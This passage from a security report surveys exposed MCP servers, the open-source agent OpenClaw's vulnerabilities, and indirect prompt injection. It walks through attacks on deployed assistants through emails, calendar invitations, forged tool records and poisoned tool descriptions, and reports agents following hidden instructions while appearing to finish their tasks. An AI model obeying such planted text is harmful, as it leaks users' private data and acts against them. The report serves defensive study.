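| Censys | Its own scans | Services that completed a handshake | 12,520, later over 21,000 |
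| Zhou and colleagues | FOFA and Shodan | Live servers, with or without a login | 7,973; 40.55% had no authentication |
| GuidePoint Security | Another search engine, Modat | Open servers of one deployment type | 2,045 |
| Padilla | Eleven sources | Servers that accepted test attacks | 414; 91.8% lacked OAuth |
| Aleinikov | A directory | Listed remote servers | 8,774; 53% had no authentication |

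The totals also include servers that are open on purpose. Cruz found some that only let AI applications read a product's public documentation, which hardly needs a login. Copies can inflate the totals too. In GuidePoint's data, one server name appeared 260 times, almost always on the same network.

Every survey misses some servers. Internet search engines can't reach servers inside company networks, where an intruder or a dishonest employee could still use them, and they can't find local servers that use the stdio transport. The surveys also leave out agents, though Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that tens of thousands of installations of OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, were exposed.

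Directories have the opposite weakness, because they can list servers that no longer exist. In September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* covered a study by the security company OX Security of 15,465 servers in three public registries. More than 2% of the 5,095 hostnames in the study no longer worked, and some were for sale. A buyer could run a malicious server at an address that agents still have in their settings.

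Automated risk scores do not show how many connections are open to strangers either. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. The researchers concluded that these warnings were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

### Who is looking for them

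Decoys show that outsiders find open servers quickly. In autumn 2025, the security company GreyNoise set up three kinds of fake MCP server: one with no login, one that required an API key, and one with a key deliberately left where attackers could find it. Outsiders discovered every one within days, but GreyNoise recorded no attacks specific to MCP.

Searches for MCP servers soon increased. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. By late January, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic, according to *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026). Most of the campaign it describes, however, aimed to resell access to other people's AI models.

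These searches also reach computers that have no MCP server. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web host with a few low-traffic sites. Requests from 49 IP addresses contained a correctly formed MCP handshake. Other requests were for the settings files of AI coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor, which can expose server addresses and keys if a developer uploads them to a website by mistake.

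A logged handshake doesn't show who sent it or why, and some probably come from researchers, since Censys and Bitsight send similar messages in their surveys. Decoys that let visitors call tools provide better evidence of intent. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises one such experiment, which unnamed researchers ran from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached a fake server with no login, 596 of them used MCP, and 24 went on to attack it. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and searched the server's store of passwords and keys 248 times. Monthly tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. Attackers later tried three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, and in two cases used them to run AI models.

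By September 2026, Wiz's decoys were also recording attacks on MCP servers and on LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI models. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the attackers ran commands, stole credentials, mined cryptocurrency and attempted prompt injection.

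## What happened when OpenClaw was released?

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, is the best documented case of an agent's first months in wide use. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a weekend project for controlling a Mac through WhatsApp. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns about the name's similarity to Claude, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later.

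The software had attracted only modest attention until then. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gained 60,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, within four days of the final renaming. By late April it had more than 3 million monthly users. When this growth began, the project had no security response team.

### The parts and what each one checks

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes four main parts of OpenClaw that handle a command. Channel adapters connect OpenClaw to messaging services such as Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp. Each adapter checks the sender against a list of approved accounts and passes the message to the gateway, which authenticates whatever connects to it.

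The agent runtime carries out the model's simple tool calls, such as reading a file, and sends others back through the gateway to the node host, a process that runs commands on the user's machine. The node host checks whether each command is on a list of permitted ones and whether the user has approved it. It then runs the command either in a container, which isolates it from most of the machine, or directly, with the user's own access. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) examined the code from February 2026 in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* and found that the main session ran outside any container by default.

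Users manage the agent from a control page in their browser, which stores a token for the gateway. By default the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. The project's documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel for connecting from elsewhere.

### One click to take over an agent

The best known flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, was in the control page. The page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it without checking whose address it was. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the page then connected to that address as soon as it loaded and sent the stored token. If a user clicked a link containing the address of an attacker's server, the attacker would receive the token and could use it to connect to the real gateway, turn off its protections and run commands on the user's machine.

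Configuring the gateway to accept connections only from its own machine did not prevent this. An outsider with the token could not reach such a gateway directly, but the user's browser could, because it ran on the same machine. A script on the attacker's web page could use the browser to connect to the gateway, much as in the DNS rebinding attack on local MCP servers. The project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), describes the browser as "the bridge". The attacker took control by connecting to the gateway, so the attack would have worked just as well against an agent whose model never followed an injected instruction.

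OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, at the end of January, before the details were public. depthfirst, the security company that found it, published its account on 1 February in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), and the project published an advisory a day later. The news site SecurityWeek covered the flaw on 3 February, which the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) gives as the date of first disclosure, even though depthfirst's account was already public. The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation as of 4 February. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

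According to SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover*, the first fix added a prompt asking the user to confirm any change of gateway address. The prompt stopped the token from being sent silently, but it relied on users to recognise a bad address. Later versions also made the gateway check the Origin header, as MCP requires of HTTP servers, and refuse connections from sites the operator had not approved.

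### The same mistake in other places

At the end of February, the security company Oasis Security (2026) published ClawJacked, another way for a web page to take over a local gateway. A script on the page connected to the gateway and guessed the password at hundreds of attempts per second, because the gateway did not limit failed attempts from its own machine. The script then registered itself as a trusted device. The gateway required the user's approval for remote devices but approved local ones automatically.

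OpenClaw's developers released a fix for ClawJacked within 24 hours of hearing about it, according to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026). ClawJacked and CVE-2026-25253 had different causes and the developers fixed them almost a month apart, although Li and colleagues treat them as one flaw. Two flaws sometimes attributed to OpenClaw, CVE-2025-49596 and CVE-2025-6514, are in other software and predate OpenClaw's release.

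The original mistake, accepting a gateway address without establishing whose it was, also turned up elsewhere in the code:

- In February, developers fixed a tool that let the model supply a gateway address of its own. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026) describes the remedy, which limits the tool to the user's own machine and the remote gateway in the user's settings.
- In March, the fault was in the setup process for remote gateways. It saved the address of any gateway it discovered on the network without asking the user to confirm it, according to GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026).
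- In April, GitLab's *GHSA-9f4w-67g7-mqwv* (2026) reported that the same setup process kept an address even after the user had declined to trust it, and then sent credentials there.
- In July, the feature that forwards messages could send the gateway's credentials to a local address chosen by the model, as GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) records.

### The 470 advisories

These were a small fraction of the flaws reported in OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 security advisories (notices that each describe a flaw) filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February, about 4 a day. Researchers filed another 150 in the last twelve days of February, more than 12 a day, while developers were still working through the first batch. Researchers filed the remaining 247 by mid-April, about 5 a day.

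| Where the flaw was | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel input (messages from outside services) | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy (the list of permitted commands) | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch (carrying out the model's tool calls) | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Others | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

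Most of the flaws that Suwansathit and colleagues examine closely are ordinary access-control failures that would also be flaws in software without a language model. In the channel adapters, developers often identified approved senders by a name that the sender could change. An operator who approved "alice" on Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, also let in anyone who changed their display name to "alice". On Telegram, a stranger could claim a username that a trusted contact had given up. Both services also assign permanent identifiers, which would have been safe to use. The developers had written an automated test to confirm that a Telegram username was enough to get in, and they changed it to confirm the opposite when they fixed the flaw. By February, researchers had reported 13 such flaws across the messaging services.

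The command policy failed because it checked commands by their text. A command can be written in many ways, and the operating system may interpret it differently from the filter. In one case, the filter blocked a dangerous option by its full name but allowed a shortened form that the program accepted as equivalent. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research found the same weakness in a proprietary coding assistant they tested in 2025. Its filter blocked one way of launching other programs from a permitted command but missed another.

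Other assessments also found mostly familiar problems. In February, MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, identified seven attack techniques that were new to OpenClaw, but people had already demonstrated or used all of them elsewhere. The security company Endor Labs reported six flaws, including missing authentication and improper access to files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, several existed because the software never checked its input.

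### Trust decided part by part

Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of the flaws to OpenClaw's design, in which each part had its own rules for whom and what to trust. Fifteen messaging adapters shared no code for identifying a sender, so their developers could each make the same mistake, and each adapter then needed its own fix.

This arrangement also let attackers combine flaws that looked less serious separately. One tool would connect to any gateway address the model gave it, which could send the gateway's token to an attacker. The gateway did not distinguish permission to run commands from permission to change the rules about them, so anyone with the token could add their own command to the approved list and have the node host run it. A single tool call could therefore lead to full control of the machine through three parts of the software, each of which relied on another to do the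 checking.

The gateway sometimes relied on callers to state their own permissions. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in which a program connecting to the gateway could declare that it had administrative permissions. The security company Cyera found a similar flaw in how OpenClaw reserved some tools for the agent's owner. OpenClaw determined whether a caller was the owner from a label that the caller supplied. The developers fixed this flaw in April. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) reports that the software now issues separate tokens to owners and others, and determines ownership only from the token.

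Cyera showed that an attacker could combine this flaw with three others, starting from either a malicious plugin or a prompt injection. Access control still matters because it determines how far an attacker can get after the model has followed a malicious instruction.

### What the advisories do not measure

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the model's context. That count understates the problem of prompt injection, because an advisory normally describes a fault that a developer can correct, and no single faulty line of code makes a model follow an instruction in an email. In those 11 cases, OpenClaw gave outside text more authority than it should have. For instance, it put the description of a Slack channel in the system prompt, and it stored messages from other agents as though the user had typed them. Developers fixed the second flaw by labelling each message with its origin. OpenClaw's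 marketplace also distributed more than a thousand malicious add-ons, which fit poorly into a count of flaws in OpenClaw's own code.

The number of advisories also depends on how hard people look for flaws. The security company AISLE used its own AI system to find 15 of the first 73 flaws in a couple of weeks. Few other projects have had as much scrutiny, so OpenClaw's total does not show that it was less secure than other agents. The total also varies with the counting rules. Li and colleagues found public trackers that listed only a little over 100 advisories by April.

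The OpenClaw project gives yet another total, 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April. It published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. The project says some of the rejected reports showed only that an agent runs commands or that someone who already has the token can misuse it. It also says new reports fell as it made the software safer, though researchers may have had other reasons to file fewer.

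The project has a stake in these judgements, which depend on what it promises to protect. OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and anyone else who can use the agent shares its access to tools. The project also treats installed plugins as trusted, so a plugin that misuses its access may do real damage without this counting as a flaw in OpenClaw.

A dispute over a February paper, *Agents of Chaos*, centered on the same question. Twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking six OpenClaw agents and reported serious failures. The project objected that the researchers had disabled its safeguards, given the agents broad access to the machine and let untrusted users talk to them. That is a fair reason not to treat the results as typical of a default installation, but many users also choose convenience over protection. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that most users set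 OpenClaw to approve actions automatically.

There is little evidence of how much harm the flaws caused. The security ratings company SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, but this does not show that attackers got in through the agent. Claw Times, republishing a VentureBeat report, describes an offer to sell access to a chief executive's computer. The buyer would also get account keys, a company database and the executive's conversations with OpenClaw, which the agent had stored as unencrypted text. OpenClaw made this break-in much more valuable, whether or not it helped the attacker get in.

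### How many agents were exposed

Published counts of OpenClaw installations on the public internet range from about 21,000 to more than 500,000. Much of the difference comes from when and how the installations were counted.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | How they identified OpenClaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Title of the control page | 21,639 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Its own scans | 40,214 |
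| Later in February | SecurityScorecard | The same scanning effort | More than 135,000 |
| Late March | Live checks cited by Li and colleagues | Not stated | More than 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys data | Software fingerprint on four ports | 63,070 |

Censys counted installations during the software's first week of mass use, when the number visible rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000. Its search matched only page titles containing the names Clawdbot or Moltbot, so it would have missed any page that already used the new name, OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard's count was still rising when the company announced it, and had more than tripled by the time *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* was published. The company counted installations rather than machines, and the first 40,214 installations were at 28,663 internet addresses.

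Counts of OpenClaw installations fell from 135,000 to 63,070 in six weeks, but the real fall could be much smaller. The two figures come from different companies, and the March search covered only four ports that OpenClaw uses, so it would have missed installations on any other port. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) interprets the drop of about 53% as operators responding to the warnings, and some of them probably did close their gateways to the internet. About half of the installations in the March count were on the Chinese cloud services of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

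The figure of 500,000 is the hardest to accept because it is about eight times the Censys figure from almost the same date, and Li and colleagues do not explain how the checks identified an installation. CyberDesserts published its exact search, so 63,070 is the better figure for late March.

Strangers could not necessarily control an exposed installation. Censys could reach most of the control pages it found in January, but they required a token. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of installations as vulnerable, which can include those that require a token but run a version with a known flaw. In April, RBC-Ukraine's *Популярний ШІ може розкрити паролі і листування*, citing the technology site Ars Technica, reported that about 63% had no authentication. The matching percentages suggest that someone misreported "vulnerable" as "without authentication". If so, nobody has published a reliable count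 of OpenClaw agents that any stranger could control.

### What the project changed

OpenClaw already had several defences by February 2026. Eykholt and colleagues list approval steps for new contacts and devices, containers for some sessions, and scans of add-ons for malicious code. But they found the permission rules difficult to understand, because separate lists applied to the whole system, to each agent, to each session and to each tool. A user could easily set the rules wrongly, and an automatic audit would not detect rules that were valid but did not match what the user wanted.

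In the spring, the project wrote down which boundaries it promised to protect, moved features out of the core program into plugins, and began to keep credentials out of prompts and logs. It also tightened its permission lists, and ordinary users lost some features they relied on. Keeping these protections up to date was difficult because the software changed so quickly. The developers had a handwritten list of settings that the model was not allowed to change, but they added new settings without updating it. GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records in May that the model could therefore change some sensitive settings.

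Version 2.0, released on 31 August, addressed the exposure problem. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026), the setup program now blocks any network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication. This protects people who would have left the gateway open by mistake, even if they don't read the documentation.

Other protections in version 2.0 remained optional or incomplete. The release added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and it did not encrypt stored credentials, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register. The release also let several people share an agent's sessions, but the project warned that the sharing controls were not a security boundary. The project considered the software ready for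 a single operator or team, but not for services that keep unrelated customers apart, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026).

In September, the project published the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) lists 24 confirmed flaws, 2 of high severity, 16 of medium and 6 of low. The developers had fixed all those that needed action. The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging because seven had been reported in the gateway alone by April, though one audit and an open stream of reports are not directly comparable. The flaws had familiar causes: permissions got lost as a request passed through several steps, the software used more than one internal name for the same thing, and it sometimes checked one action and then performed another. Agents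 already running could also keep access after the user had withdrawn it.

By November, OpenClaw had fixed the known flaws that let attackers in and blocked the most obvious unsafe way to install it, but *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still described it as a major security challenge. Eykholt and colleagues had explained in May why patches would not remove the main risk. An agent that acts with its user's full access can change its own settings and code. If it reads a hostile web page or file and follows the instructions in it, it could switch off its own protections, even if every connection to it is secure.

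## Can text that an agent reads take command of it?

Text that an agent reads can take command of it. Researchers have taken over assistants from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google using only an email or a calendar invitation. The companies blocked those attacks, but the underlying weakness is in how language models take in text.

### Orders and data in one sequence

A language model has one input, a sequence of text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the email example, everything from the developer's instructions to the strangers' emails is in this one sequence. From all of it, the model computes how likely each possible next text token is:

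P(next text token | all text tokens so far)

The runtime selects one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Nothing in this calculation establishes who has the right to give instructions, so a stranger's email can affect the result just as the user's request does.

Developers use special markers to show where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool result begins, and they train models to give instructions under some markers priority over others. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and they work only as well as the training did. Training can make a model less likely to follow a stranger's instruction, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings. A processor, by contrast, can mark an area of memory as data and block anything stored there from running.

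In 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this problem in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They showed that outsiders could steer applications built on language models, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, by placing instructions in material the applications would retrieve.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express the attack as a formula. In simplified notation, I stands for the legitimate instructions, T for data that outsiders cannot alter, U for data that they can, and A for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. The attack succeeds when the model behaves almost as if A had been among the instructions:

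model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

A test of Manus, an agent that can read its user's Gmail, shows that an agent can recognize a hostile instruction and still follow it. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the security company Salt Labs sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus warned the user about it. But the researchers noticed that Manus had been trying to carry out the instruction until a separate check interrupted it. They then disguised harmless code with an obscure encoding, and Manus decoded and ran it before issuing a warning. Manus's developers have since patched the flaw.

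### Three attacks on deployed products

The security company Aim Security published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails and documents and adding relevant passages to the model's context. The attacker emailed the user instructions worded as if for a human reader, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections did not catch them. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Copilot about a topic mentioned in the email.

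Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's internal material. The email's instructions were to put sensitive information into the web address of an image in Copilot's reply, and the user's browser sent that information out when it loaded the image. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through one of Microsoft's own services. The user did not have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

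ZombieAgent, which the security company Radware found in ChatGPT, also began with an email. ChatGPT can connect to services such as Gmail and cloud storage. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* explains that an attacker could hide text in a message by making it white on white or shrinking it to nothing. When the user asked ChatGPT to read the email, the hidden text could make ChatGPT collect private data and send it to the attacker. After an earlier attack, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address. Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each character, which ChatGPT opened in the order that spelled out the data.

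The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's network could not detect them. Radware also showed that the text could arrive in an uploaded file, store an instruction in ChatGPT's memory for later conversations, or spread to other people through the inbox. Radware reported that OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025, but did not describe the fix.

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's Gemini that needed only a calendar invitation. The attacker put instructions in the event's description, and they took effect when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether there were any meetings on Tuesday. According to The Hacker News, Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. With the calendar settings many companies use, the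 attacker could read the summary in the new event. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

Closing one route of attack leaves others open, as ZombieAgent showed when it bypassed an earlier fix. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that developers cannot solve indirect prompt injection once and move on.

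### The lethal trifecta

In all three attacks, the assistant had access to private data, read text from a stranger and had a way to send data out. Simon Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta in June 2025. If an agent lacks any of these elements, an outsider cannot use it to steal private data this way, even if its model follows every hostile instruction.

A mailbox provides the whole combination: it holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send mail to anyone. TechRadar cites a 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in which 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email and 33% to their web browser. Fewer had given access to health apps (23%) or financial accounts (20%), but an agent that can read email may find much of the same information there.

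Developers can easily overlook ways for an attacker to obtain data through an agent. Blocking Gemini from contacting outside websites would not have stopped the calendar attack, because the data never left Google Calendar. According to The Hacker News, the security company Praetorian warns that any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to may also expose data to an attacker.

The trifecta is also a test only for data theft. An agent that can delete files or spend money may do serious harm without reading private data or sending it out. The instruction planted in Amazon Q, for example, was meant to destroy the user's files and cloud resources.

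### False data instead of false orders

An attacker can misdirect an agent without giving it an order at all. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. The attacker's text imitates information that the agent has reason to trust, such as the name of a message's sender, and the agent continues with its user's task on the basis of a falsehood. In the notation above, the attacker's text now passes for trusted data:

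model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

A mail tool might return each email as a record with separate fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender, so an attacker controls only the subject and body. But the attacker can write a body containing text that looks like the end of this record and the start of a second one, from a colleague of the user.

Ordinary software would not accept the second record, because the mail tool marks any punctuation in the body as plain text and a conventional program follows those marks exactly. A model relies on resemblance, so it may treat the forged email as real even if the punctuation is wrong. GPT-5.2 accepted forgeries that used dollar signs instead of quotation marks almost as often as it accepted better imitations.

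The researchers attacked several real products this way. A browser agent typically works from a summary of the web page in which each button has a number. An attacker can post a product review containing a fake entry for a "Read More" button, with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. If someone asks the agent to summarise the reviews, it may try to click "Read More" to see more of them and buy the product instead.

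The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and a browser agent called Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked for the user's approval first, but its prompt did not show which element it was about to click. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an outsider cannot predict.

Coding agents were vulnerable to forged records of who said what. For example, a developer might ask an agent to apply a fix from a software project's discussion page only if the project's maintainer posted it. A stranger could post a comment that contains a second, forged comment in the maintainer's name, with a malicious command. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted the forged comment.

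The same three agents also accepted a forged record of their own work. A stranger proposed a change to a project, with a description that included a fake entry showing that the agent had already fetched the new code and that the code was harmless. The agent then merged the real, malicious code without looking at it.

All three coding agents ask for approval by default before they run a command. That offered little protection here, because the on-screen explanation was based on the model's mistaken reading and made the command look safe. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

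Choi and colleagues measured the weakness by first asking six models simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. When the results were in JSON, a common format for structured data, the models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts. On summaries of web pages, the rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

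They then tested complete agents running GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's simulated office, banking and travel tasks. AgentDojo's 935 existing attacks, which plant orders, succeeded 0.2% of the time, while the 108 new attacks, which plant false data, succeeded 49.1% of the time. A prompt-injection filter caught about a third of the planted orders but none of the false data, which contains nothing that looks like an order. Other protections did better, but the only one that stopped every attack also prevented most ordinary work.

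| Protection added to the agent | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks actions against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in its strictest mode, which tracks where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

The 0.2% figure comes from attacks in a test published in 2024, which nobody adapted to GPT-5.2, so it does not show that planted orders have stopped working. The attacks with false data require the attacker to know how the agent formats its data. An attacker can usually learn the format of tool results by running the agent and watching it. The format that separates one tool call from the next can be harder to discover, and the researchers had to trick the models into revealing it.

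### Instructions in tool descriptions

Tools can carry hostile text even if nothing they fetch is hostile. An MCP server's tool descriptions enter the model's context before the user asks for anything. In tool poisoning, the server's author hides instructions for the model in a tool's name, description or parameters. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) credits the security company Invariant Labs with disclosing the attack in April 2025, when it used poisoned descriptions to extract data through Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor.

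An attack may work without the agent ever calling the poisoned tool. The tool's description can contain instructions for the model to use a legitimate tool, such as one that reads files. The request then comes from the user's own agent, with the user's permissions.

An agent can follow an attacker's instructions and still finish the user's task correctly, so the user may notice nothing. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a description that told the model to report each completed task to the attacker's logging tool. The report was meant to include the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, the server's response and the agent's answer. They used four models and five MCP servers, including those for GitHub and PayPal. In the 18 combinations of model and server where the tools worked properly, the attack succeeded between 62.64% and 100% of the time. In 16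 of the 18, the share of tasks the agent completed changed by less than seven percentage points.

These results apply when the user has enabled the attacker's server and the application lets the agent call the logging tool without separate approval. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. But a correct answer is clearly not evidence that an agent did only what its user wanted.

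A server's author can also give a tool an honest description until the user approves it, then replace the description in a later session. Security researchers call this a rug pull. An application could detect the change by storing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each description at approval and comparing it the next time, but Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that did so.

### A test of 12 frameworks and 18 models

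Most developers build agents with a framework, a software library that handles the loop between model and tools. Shaikh and Montaruli tested whether frameworks offer any protection against poisoned tools. They compared eleven frameworks and the OpenAI interface without a framework, which they count as the twelfth. They ran each with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

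In each run, an agent received a harmless request and had access to an honest MCP server with five tools for handling files and web requests, and to a malicious one with poisoned tools. A shared folder contained a planted secret, and a separate server recorded any attempt to contact the attacker's address. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a model produced the call the attacker wanted. This test also checked whether the call ran and whether the secret arrived.

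Excluding errors and skipped runs, attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 cases (22.9%). The definition of success was broad. The secret demonstrably reached the attacker's address in 255 cases (2.8% of all cases), and in another 487 the agent contacted that address without delivering the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent carried out some other part of the attack, usually by calling a tool on the malicious server. That tool only recorded the calls, but a real attacker would have received whatever the agent put in them.

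Frameworks made little difference. Nine of the twelve had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the bare OpenAI interface was among them. The three exceptions had accidental causes:

- AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because the part of it that runs tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request.
- Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects tools with duplicate names, which happened to block the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied the name of an honest tool.
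- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as program code, which seems to make hostile text in them more effective.

None of the twelve checked descriptions for instructions. The choice of model mattered far more.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
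| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were much safer than its older ones, but Mistral's were less safe. A model can recognise an attack and still follow it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the description was a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

The lowest rates may understate how vulnerable the models are. The scenarios build on published techniques, which developers may have used in training, and are not adapted to particular models. A low rate can also mean that a model is bad at using tools, since an agent that cannot complete a web request cannot leak a secret through one, and the study did not measure how well the models performed without an attack. It also included no Gemini model, only Google's smaller open-weight Gemma 3.

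The researchers made five disclosures to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that host applications should review tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, said its library was supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft said its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet servers themselves, though it promised to explain the risk in its documentation.

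These replies are most persuasive for servers that run on the user's own computer. Such a server already has the user's access and could read the secret file itself. A poisoned description is more useful to the operator of a remote server, because the agent can open files and accounts that the server cannot reach. The study ran its servers locally, but a remote server would send the model the same descriptions.

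Checking descriptions would help only partly. The researchers' simple scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions. Six of the nine only advised the model to use a related tool.

### Malicious add-ons and packages

A malicious skill can attack through the model, through ordinary code, or through the user who reads its setup guide. An attacker who persuades the user to install malware does not need to deceive the model. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on OpenClaw's marketplace and found that 341 were malicious. Most of these had setup guides that directed users to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually password-stealing malware.

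Criminals have used the same disguise elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign that spread malware through about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers to get into public directories of AI tools. In July, the security company ESET also reported a large rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets (Palmer, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, 2026).

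Installing software from the right source does not protect users if an attacker has taken over that source. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI models, under its real name on the main index of Python packages. These versions stole passwords and keys from computers that installed them. Programs like LiteLLM are attractive targets because they often hold keys for several AI providers.

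A legitimate package can also let an attacker in through a flaw. mcp-remote is a program that connects applications designed for local MCP servers to remote ones. In July 2025, the security company JFrog disclosed that a malicious server could send mcp-remote a specially written address for the OAuth login page, which made it run the attacker's commands on the user's computer when it tried to open the address (CVE-2025-6514). The developers fixed the flaw by making mcp-remote handle the address safely. This conventional repair has no equivalent for a model that reads a malicious email.

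### Attempts by criminals

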